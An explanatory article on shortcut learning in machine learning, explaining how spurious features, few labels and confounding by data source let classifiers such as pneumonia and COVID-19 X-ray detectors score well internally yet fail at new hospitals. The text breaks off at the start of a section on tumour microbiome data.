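# Spurious artifacts and scarce labels: why shortcuts learned from high-dimensional data fail on unseen data

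## What a shortcut is, and why few labels and many features invite one

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model reaches high accuracy by relying on a pattern that has little to do with its task. The accuracy collapses on new data where the pattern no longer accompanies the right answer. Examples come from medical imaging, genomics, drug discovery, language processing and game-playing programs, and also from animals. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours on the walls of a maze but were smelling the paint. The rats lost this ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Later surveys, such as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*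 (2024), start from this definition.

Most of the models in question learn from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the model should give. The measurable properties of the input are its features, and in a digital image every pixel value is a feature. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model to make its average error over the training examples as small as possible. This procedure does not take into account why a feature goes with a label, so the model can use any feature that lowers the error.

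### The terms, with one example

Suppose two hospitals want a program that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. The northern hospital is a referral centre for cancer, and 95% of the lesions it photographs are melanomas. The southern hospital runs a screening clinic, where 5% of the lesions photographed are melanomas. Each hospital supplies 50,000 photographs. The lamps in the northern hospital give all its photographs a bluish tint.

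An irregular border is a *core feature* of these photographs, a property that the task is about. The tint is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, and its link to the label can change. The tint is also an *artifact* because it comes from the way the hospital collected its data; traces of processing or labelling are artifacts too. The hospital is a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both the input (through the lamps) and the label (through the kind of patient who comes) and so links the two. A model that has learned "blue means melanoma" has learned a *shortcut*, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature.

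A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious feature in the data, and the data can contain many spurious features that a given model ignores. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, makes this distinction in its definitions. It defines an attribute *a* as an artifact for the label *y* when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), which means that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label in the training data. Which of these attributes the trained model exploits is a separate, causal question. An irregular border and a blue tint both satisfy the inequality, so it cannot by itself separate core features from spurious ones. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the program's purpose. The tint would be the core feature for a program that files photographs by hospital.

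Spurious links also differ in where they come from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a link world-induced if it exists outside the dataset and sampling-induced if data collection created it. Melanoma's link to sun-damaged skin around a mole is world-induced, since it holds in the general population, whereas its link to the blue tint is sampling-induced, since it exists only because of who photographed which patients.

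### Expensive labels, cheap features

In the melanoma example, the label costs far more than the photograph. A nurse can take the photograph in seconds, but to find out whether the lesion is a melanoma, a doctor has to cut out tissue and a pathologist has to examine it under a microscope. For rare diseases, the number of patients also limits the number of labels, however large the budget.

In drug chemistry the label is a laboratory measurement of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and several new projects exist only to produce such labels. The University of Oxford describes OpenBind as an £8 million consortium that plans to generate more than 500,000 structures and binding measurements in five years, a twentyfold increase over all public data from the past half-century, which implies that those data total roughly 25,000. University of Leeds' *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026)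 reports that the first instalment held 925 binding events from 699 compounds, with binding strengths for 601 of them. Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery* repeats the consortium's figure of 800 measurements in seven months and adds that datasets of this size often used to take several years. The five-year plan requires an average of over 8,000 a month, so most of the planned increase in speed is still to come. A second project, LIGAND-AI, has 18 partners and a budget of more than €60 million, according to a company announcement, EIN Presswire's *Enamine and Chemspace Join IHI Project LIGAND-AI* (2026).

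Each example, by contrast, provides many features with almost no extra effort. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, holds 150,528 colour values. A gene-activity chip measures tens of thousands of genes from a single sample. Researchers therefore often have far more features than labelled examples, and this imbalance is the first source of spurious features.

### Coincidence

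Let *n* be the number of labelled examples and *p* the number of features. Suppose, for simplicity, that each feature is a yes-or-no property that behaves like a fair coin and has no connection to the label. Such a feature agrees with all *n* labels with probability 2^(−n). A feature that disagrees with every label is just as useful, because the model only has to invert it, and that event has the same probability. Together they give 2^(1−n), and the expected number of perfect but meaningless predictors among *p* features is

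p · 2^(1−n).

In a study that measures 20,000 genes in 10 patients, five sick and five healthy, the expected number of such genes is 20,000/512, or about 39. Each additional label halves that number, so with 20 patients it falls to 20,000/524,288, or about 0.04.

The formula does not require the features to be independent, because expected values still add when they are not. Dependence changes how the matches are spread across studies. For example, genes that rise and fall together produce no match in most studies and a whole cluster in a few.

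Having 20 patients helps less than it seems to. About eight of the 20,000 genes will still agree, or disagree, with at least 18 of the 20 labels by chance. A model that can combine features also has many more candidates, since there are about 200 million pairs of genes. If each gene behaves like an independent fair coin, so does the rule "exactly one of these two genes is active" for each pair. About 380 pairs should then fit all 20 labels perfectly.

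Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, derive the same expression, 2^(1−n), for a slightly different event, in which a meaningless binary feature takes the same value in all *n* examples of a rare class. In their setting, examples of the common class are plentiful and can show that the feature is meaningless, because about half of them will share that value. But a copyright tag that happens to appear in the few rare examples may hardly occur in the common ones, and then no number of common examples will show that it is meaningless.

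Most measurements are continuous, and there the counterpart of a perfect match is a high correlation, a measure of linear association that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation that two unrelated quantities show in a sample scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of *p* such values lies roughly √(2 ln p) standard deviations out, so the largest chance correlation is about

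√(2 ln p / n).

For 20,000 features and 100 examples, this comes to 0.45. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives the limiting distribution. For independent features, *n* times the squared maximum is close to 2 ln p − ln ln p, which makes the typical maximum slightly smaller, at 0.42. The number of examples affects the chance correlation much more than the number of features does. Four times as many examples halve it, while raising it by 40% requires squaring the number of features, from 20,000 to 400 million.

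Combinations of features can match a target by chance even more closely than single features can. In *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) simulated 60 observations of 6,400 unrelated variables 1,000 times, and looked for the four variables whose weighted sum came closest to one chosen variable. The best weighted sum was practically indistinguishable from the chosen variable. If that variable were a gene that causes a disease, four irrelevant genes would predict the disease about as well.

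Real data give similar fits. In gene-activity data from 90 people, Fan and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method picked 25 of them, and the fitted values correlated with the true ones at 0.92. That correlation should be compared with the best fit that any 25 out of 47,292 irrelevant measurements could reach by luck, which is itself very high with 90 people.

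### Confounding by source

The blue tint is different. It goes with melanoma in the 100,000 photographs because the northern hospital has both the lamps and the cancer patients, so it will also go with melanoma in the next 100,000 from the same two hospitals. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, where they describe a spurious relationship as either coincidental or confounded by an external variable. In their review, Fan, Han and Liu compare the two kinds to encounters in a big city. One may see two strangers who look alike, which is a coincidence, or run into an acquaintance, which is unplanned but rests on a real connection.

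The same review shows how to distinguish chance correlations from real ones. Using 148 prostate-cancer samples with readings for 12,719 genes, it fitted one gene's activity from the others and computed how strongly each gene correlated with the part the fit left unexplained. It then shuffled the samples, which destroys any real connection and leaves only chance correlations. The unshuffled data had more large correlations than the shuffled data, so chance could not account for all of them. According to the review, pooled data are especially prone to these non-chance correlations because different sources generate their data in different ways.

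How much evidence do 100,000 photographs contain about such connections? On the look of lesions, a great deal. On the way hospitals differ from one another, they contain two observations, since every northern picture repeats the same lamp and every southern picture repeats its absence. The hospital is here the *independent source*: a hospital, laboratory, batch or annotator whose habits all of its examples share. Statisticians who sample patients within clinics have long had a formula for the resulting loss. With *k* sources that supply *m* examples each, the effective sample size is

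k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ICC),

where ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how much alike the examples from one source are, from 0 (no more than any others) to 1 (identical). *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper on heart-muscle cells, works through a case with 10 animals, 20 cells from each and an ICC of 0.5. The 200 cells are worth about 19 independent ones.

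The tint has an ICC of 1, so the formula returns 2 however many pictures each hospital adds. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes this extreme case for surveys, where measuring more than one member of a cluster brings no advantage if all its members are identical. With this many pictures per hospital, even mild similarity greatly reduces the number of independent observations. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical ICC range for teaching programmes and clinical sites that includes 0.05. At that value, two hospitals with 50,000 pictures each amount to about 40 independent observations.

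The coincidence formula also applies when we count sources instead of examples. Suppose that hospitals have many yes-or-no habits (a lamp, a ruler in the frame, a file format), each decided by a coin toss at each hospital. With one high-cancer and one low-cancer hospital, a habit separates them with probability 2^(1−2), or one half, so about 500 out of 1,000 habits match the label. More photographs from those two hospitals would not reduce that number. With five hospitals of each kind, the probability falls to 1/512, and about two habits remain.

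Theoretical work on learning from several sources supports this, though results differ on how many sources are necessary. The guarantee in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) depends separately on the number of sources and the number of examples within each. In the linear setting of *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), a method needs one source more than the number of spurious dimensions, or about half as many if it can use two classes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proves a more pessimistic bound, in which the number of sources grows with the size of the model's internal representation, but two sources were often enough in its experiments. Two can be enough for the tint. Every picture from the northern hospital is blue, melanoma or not, so a method that is given each picture's source can detect that the tint doesn't distinguish melanoma within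 either hospital. Ordinary training pools the pictures without this information.

Scarce labels also aggravate confounding. The full collection contains 5,000 photographs that contradict the tint (2,500 harmless moles in the north and 2,500 melanomas in the south), but a sample of 100 would contain only about five. Hackstein and Bender ran a similar experiment on tissue images. They used only 100 images of the rare class, and took 90% of that class and 10% of the common one from the same hospital. When the classes were equal in size, the classifier relied partly on colour saturation, which indicated the hospital, and its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and hospital was the lowest in the series. Adding images of the common class improved accuracy at first. With thirty times as many, accuracy dropped again, which they attributed to the class imbalance itself.

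*SpurAudio* (2026) tests methods that must recognise a class of sounds from only one or five labelled recordings. Accuracy was highest when the test recordings had the same kind of background noise as the labelled recordings of their class. It fell when the background differed, and fell further when the background matched labelled recordings of the wrong class.

### Which test notices

Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. This *held-out test* uses new examples from the same source as the training data. An *external test* uses data from a source not used in training. External data are often *out-of-distribution*, meaning that the features or their relationship to the label differ from those in the training data.

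Testing on held-out examples exposes coincidental fits, because a meaningless gene is right only about 50% of the time on new patients. Of the 39 genes that fit 10 patients perfectly, an average of 0.04 would also fit 10 more, the same number as if all 20 patients had been used from the start. This works only if the held-out examples are not used for selection. If someone tries 1,000 worthless rules on the same 10 held-out patients, on average one will get all 10 right.

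A confounded feature passes the held-out test because the photographs the developers set aside come from the same two hospitals and have the same lamps. Testing on more held-out photographs only makes the 95% estimate more precise. The feature fails when the photographs come from a different source, so developers need an external test to detect the problem.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the gap with an artificial task in which a plain three-layer network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve both this task and its held-out test: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and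 category. They sort decision rules into nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also pass the held-out test, and only some of those work on systematically different data. Shortcuts are rules that pass the held-out test but fail on systematically different data. For example, a pneumonia detector used a shortcut when it recognised hospitals by a metal token in their X-rays.

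*Underspecification* means that many different rules fit the training data and pass the held-out test equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) identifies it as a key reason why models behave unexpectedly badly in use, and notes that developers often treat such rules as interchangeable because their test scores are the same. Ye and colleagues observe that small datasets are especially likely to be underspecified. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut opportunities do not go away when a dataset merely grows by some orders of magnitude. This is because growth usually means more examples per source.

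Underspecification alone does not determine which rule a model will pick. In practice, training often favours the shortcut even where the core feature would suffice. *Overparameterised* models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, can also keep the shortcut by memorising the few photographs that contradict it and following the tint for the rest.

### Why accuracy falls, and when it does not

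The simplest case is a model that looks only at the tint. If S is the label predicted from the tint and Y is the true label, the model is right on a photograph exactly when S = Y. Its accuracy is therefore P(S = Y), which is 95% in both the training data and the held-out test.

Now let the data change. If the tint becomes unrelated to the disease, in a collection with equally many melanomas and harmless moles, the two agree half the time and accuracy is 50%. If the link reverses, say because the hospitals exchange lamps, they agree in 5% of cases and accuracy is 5%. Compare a model that goes by the border of the lesion and is right 90% of the time everywhere:

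| Data | Tint and label agree | Accuracy of the tint rule | Accuracy of the border rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two hospitals | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Tint unrelated to label | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Link reversed | 5% | 5% | 90% |

On held-out photographs from the training hospitals, the tint rule scores five points higher, so a developer who compares those scores would choose it. Its later errors are systematic, so they do not average out over more photographs, and a second model trained on the same data is likely to make them too. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes models that over-rely on shortcuts as accurate on average but no better than random guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed. Where it is reversed, a rule that uses only the shortcut would do worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

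Most models combine a shortcut with other evidence, so they lose less accuracy than a model that uses the shortcut alone. For example, a rule that follows the tint on a random half of the photographs and the border on the rest would score 92.5%, 70% and 47.5% in the three situations.

Average accuracy can also hide the failure. Suppose a third hospital has ordinary lamps and 2% of its lesions are melanomas. No photograph is blue, so the tint rule classifies every lesion as harmless. It is right 98% of the time but misses every melanoma. Researchers therefore often report the *worst-group error*, the error rate in the subgroup on which the model does worst. In the original data, the tint rule has an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%, because it misclassifies every harmless mole from the north and every melanoma from the south.

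If a shortcut's accuracy equals the rate at which it agrees with the label, the shortcut keeps working wherever that agreement persists. The tint rule would work well enough at the two original hospitals as long as their lamps and patients stay the same. A rule based on sun-damaged skin might work at hospitals in many countries, because the link between sun damage and the label exists in the population and doesn't depend on equipment. Whether a shortcut fails therefore depends partly on where people use it. An external test at a third hospital with the same lamps and referral pattern would not reveal the problem, whereas new lamps in the north could make the model fail without any change of hospital.

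## Chest X-rays: models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token. The researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. As far as they knew, nobody had yet checked whether neural networks for X-rays stay accurate at hospitals that supplied no training data.

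At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this difference came from the patients. Most Mount Sinai images were taken with portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling may also have contributed, since Mount Sinai X-rays were counted as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

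The study measures performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They obtained these AUCs on new images:

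| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score can be higher than both because knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, then in about 73% of such pairs the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model can rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so a model that used only the hospital would have to guess and would be right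 half the time. In the last 2%, it would rank the pair wrongly. Its score would therefore be 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that used only each hospital's average pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

In Indiana, the joint network had the highest score of the three networks, 0.815, so there is no sign that pooling made it worse. But the pooled test made it look much better than it was. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

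Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right on 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right were strong clues. Covering them would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 patches, an average of 36 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the network was detecting differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

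A network can be trained to identify the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network also learned to identify it. To test that, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
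|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the disease, the internal and external scores were nearly equal. As the hospitals' pneumonia rates moved apart, the internal score rose but the external score did not. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the sets were meant to differ only in these rates. It is less certain that the imbalance also made the networks worse in Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the 95% confidence interval for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps the interval for the worst one (0.552 to 0.730).

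Building a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem either, because one hospital can contain several independent sources of images. A network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

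### COVID-19: positive and negative images from separate collections

The 1,353 NIH images with pneumonia and the nearly 28,000 Mount Sinai images without it still contradicted the hospital shortcut. The first COVID-19 detectors were developed without such counterexamples. Images of the new disease were scarce, so developers collected positive images wherever they could find them and took negative ones from existing archives.

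In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind and trained networks on it as earlier papers had. The COVID-19 images came from a public repository of 408 X-rays from 262 patients. Most of these images had been cropped from figures in scientific publications. The negative images were the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used, all of which predate the disease.

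The paper calls this design near worst-case confounding. If all positive images come from one collection and all negative images from another, every systematic difference between the collections predicts the label perfectly. A marker style, a type of cropping or a way of positioning patients then predicts the label as well as the disease itself does, and is often easier to learn. Unlike the two hospitals in the melanoma example, neither collection contains both classes, so giving a method the source of each image does not help. Unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular family of remedies, trains a model so that the source cannot be inferred from its internal representation. When source and diagnosis coincide, this also removes the information about the diagnosis. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, that such techniques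 help with weaker associations but not with a perfect one.

For the external test the team used a second dataset, from the region of Valencia in Spain. Its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital and its 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the same regional system. The team expected less confounding here and also trained networks on this dataset, with the first one as the external test. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs:

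| Training data | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The paper describes the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 as a loss of half the predictive performance, counting only the AUC above 0.5, which is what guessing achieves. By the same measure, the Valencia networks lost about 60%. Collecting both classes in one region did not help, perhaps because the Valencia collections still came from different hospitals and covered different years.

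Accuracy can also fall because the external task is harder, so a fall alone does not prove that a network used a shortcut. Images in scientific publications tend to show clear signs of disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The accuracy gap remained. It also remained with much simpler models, which is evidence against the idea that only very flexible networks pick up such confounders.

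### What the networks looked at

The team used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to a prediction, to find the shortcuts. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also highlighted the letters and tokens that mark left and right, arrows added to the images for publication, the edges and bottom corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one COVID-19 image, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

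The team then trained a generative adversarial network to turn negative images into plausible COVID-19 images and vice versa. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but it often also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. Because the lungs and the markers changed together, the test does not measure how much each contributed to the classifiers' decisions.

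In a more direct test, DeGrave and colleagues swapped only the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. They report that this raised the negative patient's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to roughly 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. For the positive patient, the swap lowered the probability more than any random patch did, but the estimate stayed at about 99%, so the network must have used other cues as well. One was the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the COVID-19 images. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the estimated odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, although the probability stayed below 1%.

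These are individual images from a few networks, but Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team created and audited hundreds of models, because chance in training can produce a range of models from the same instructions. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that doctors rarely or never relied on such models, because they usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

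### An external test can share the shortcut

So far the external test has exposed the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network can also pass the test while relying on the shortcut, because the external data may contain the same link between the spurious feature and the label.

If men make up a larger share of COVID-19 patients than of other patients in both datasets, a network that recognises men will score above chance in both without having learned anything about lungs. A feature such as sex helps the network at a new hospital only if the network can recognise it there and it correlates with the label there too. The team tested the first condition for sex and for the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Networks trained on one dataset recognised both features in the other with an AUC of at least 0.949.

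The second condition can fail even when the first holds. In the public repository, 26% of the images were taken from front to back, compared with 40% of the NIH images. In Valencia, the share was 58% among positive images and 5% among negative ones. A network that had learned from the first dataset that front-to-back images are less likely to show COVID-19 would have recognised the view correctly in Valencia, but the association was reversed there, so using it would have made the predictions less accurate. But the patient's position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so this shortcut could have raised the external score.

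DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed. The networks trained on the first dataset kept slightly more than half of their above-chance performance, so for them the conclusion holds only if the shared shortcuts contributed more than a trivial amount.

Shared shortcuts are likely wherever hospitals follow the same medical practice. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. In the NIH data, many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" already show the tube. A network that detects tubes could score well at many external hospitals, since they all treat the condition this way, but it would fail on untreated patients in an emergency department. Measuring the error separately for patients without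 a tube would reveal this problem, whereas testing at more hospitals would not, because the network would miss pneumothorax only in patients who have no tube.

### Estimating the loss without a second hospital

Developers often have no external data. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate external performance using only data from the training hospital. The study used 13 datasets with 207,487 patients, including X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings (ECGs), lung sounds and written discharge summaries. It focuses on data acquisition bias, meaning confounding by the equipment that different wards use.

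Their method destroys the medical content of the data and checks whether a model can still predict the label. They put the pixels of each X-ray in random order, with a new order in each round of training. This removes the lungs, ribs and heart and preserves only the number of pixels at each brightness level. They also shuffle ECGs in time, and shuffle the words in texts and the letters within words. If a model trained on such data still predicts better than chance on new shuffled data, it must be using overall statistics such as brightness, which the researchers regard as traces of acquisition.

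The amount by which the shuffled model beats chance then serves as a correction:

estimated external AUC = held-out AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5.

On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, the normal model had a held-out AUC of 0.85 and the shuffled model 0.63. The difference from chance is 0.13, so the estimate is about 0.72 (0.73 before rounding of the inputs). On CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, the normal model scored 0.73. A selection of the results follows:

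| Training data | Held-out AUC | Shuffled AUC | Corrected estimate | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert X-rays, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
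| Average of all training sets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The paper's overestimate of "up to 20% on average" refers to the average gap of 0.20 between held-out and external AUC. In single comparisons, the gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.37. The corrected estimate was too low by 0.04 on average, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that figure. The typical error, regardless of direction, was about 0.05, still far smaller than 0.20.

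The correction works less well on some data. For models trained on CheXpert, the uncorrected held-out score was closer to the external result than the corrected one. For ECGs, the corrected estimate was 0.18 too low, hardly better than no correction. One explanation is that the shuffled model's score reflects how much a network can learn from brightness and similar statistics. The normal model can also use the anatomy, so it may rely on those statistics less, and subtracting the full amount would then correct too much.

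Shuffling could also make the estimate of a model's real performance too low if a disease changes the statistics that shuffling preserves. For example, fluid in the lungs makes an X-ray whiter at any hospital. Ong Ly and colleagues checked for this by taking the models trained on shuffled data and testing them on shuffled data from elsewhere. For chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.53, so almost nothing the models had learned carried over. For ECGs, it was 0.60, which suggests that some of the signal was real and fits the large error of the ECG estimate.

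The method can also miss small artifacts. Shuffling scatters the pixels of a metal token or a chest tube along with those of the lungs, and a small object barely changes the overall brightness. The test would therefore not detect much of what DeGrave and colleagues found on their saliency maps, even though it flagged COVID-19 X-rays for other reasons.

### Auditing the data instead of the model

A model can learn a shortcut only if a feature predicts the label and the model can detect that feature in the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method that uses these two conditions to rank a dataset's recorded attributes before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. An attribute can describe the patient, such as age, or how the data were collected, such as the clinic or the camera.

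*Utility* measures how much an attribute A reveals about the label Y. It is the mutual information between the two,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H stands for entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. In the melanoma example half of all photographs show melanomas, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once we know the hospital, the answer is 95% certain and the uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits. The hospital therefore has a mutual information of 0.71 bits with the label. G-AUDIT also adjusts the measure for chance and for the number of categories, so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

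*Detectability* measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. G-AUDIT trains a network to predict A, runs it on images it was not trained on, and computes the mutual information between the predicted and true values. When the disease affects how the image looks, the network could predict A by recognising the disease. For example, if most photographs from one year show melanomas, it could predict the year by recognising melanomas. In such cases G-AUDIT trains separate networks on the malignant and the benign images, so that the diagnosis cannot help predict the year.

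Drenkow and colleagues applied this to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. The year of the photograph and the height and width of the image ranked highest, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89. These attributes are unrelated to skin but can indicate the type of camera or the clinic. The networks could recover the original height and width even after the researchers had resized and cropped all images to the same format.

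The other attributes show why both measures are necessary. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.42), but its utility was zero, so it offered no shortcut to this diagnosis. Age had a utility of 0.035, not far below the year's, but its detectability was only 0.11. Core features can also score high, so someone with medical knowledge still has to decide whether a highly ranked attribute is a core feature or a shortcut.

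To measure how much a utility as small as 0.05 could reduce accuracy, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how well it predicted the label, and tested the resulting models on images where the mark pointed to the wrong label. At the utilities they had found for year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper bound, because the mark was perfectly detectable and its link with the label was completely reversed. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier form of the method, identified nearly imperceptible artifacts in medical images and checked this result against hundreds of trained models.

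Such an audit can reveal shortcuts that no accuracy test would, because an attribute's utility is high even when the test data share its link with the label. Developers can also audit the external data beforehand to learn whether the test can expose a given shortcut. For the first COVID-19 dataset, they could have seen the danger without training a network, from a simple table of diagnoses by collection. The audit also identifies a possible cause, whereas after a fall in external accuracy developers still have to search for one.

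G-AUDIT does not show whether a particular model will use an attribute, and it can only rank attributes that someone recorded. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) mentions rulers among the visible artifacts that earlier studies had found medical image models to rely on, but the ISIC audit could not rank rulers because they were not among its attributes. If rulers appear mainly in photographs from certain years, the year attribute may point to the problem, but if clinics use them for suspicious lesions every year, no attribute in the audit would. An external test at a clinic without rulers could detect the resulting error even if nobody had thought of rulers. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it would miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination, like the pairs of genes in the coincidence example, unless developers entered the combination as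 a separate attribute.

Auditing a trained model helps show which of the patterns available in the data it has picked up, though this too requires recorded attributes. ShortKit-ML, the software of Cajas and colleagues, tests whether a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts each image, still reveal an attribute such as sex among patients with the same diagnosis. On 2,000 CheXpert X-rays and seven models, between six and eight of 13 detection methods flagged sex. However, three of the 13 also flagged a shortcut in every artificial dataset that contained none. Without those three, the count falls to between three and five out of ten. Even a correct detection only shows that the information is present in the embedding, much as information about the hospital was present in the pneumonia X-rays. To find out whether the diagnosis depends on it, researchers still have to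 change the feature and see whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers.

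## Microbes in tumours: a signal created by data processing

An X-ray carries traces of its hospital before any developer sees it, but data processing can also add traces that were never in the samples. This happened in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020), which searched for microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of genetic sequences from tumours. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, called reads. They read whatever DNA a sample contains, so a tumour should also yield reads from any bacteria or viruses living in it.

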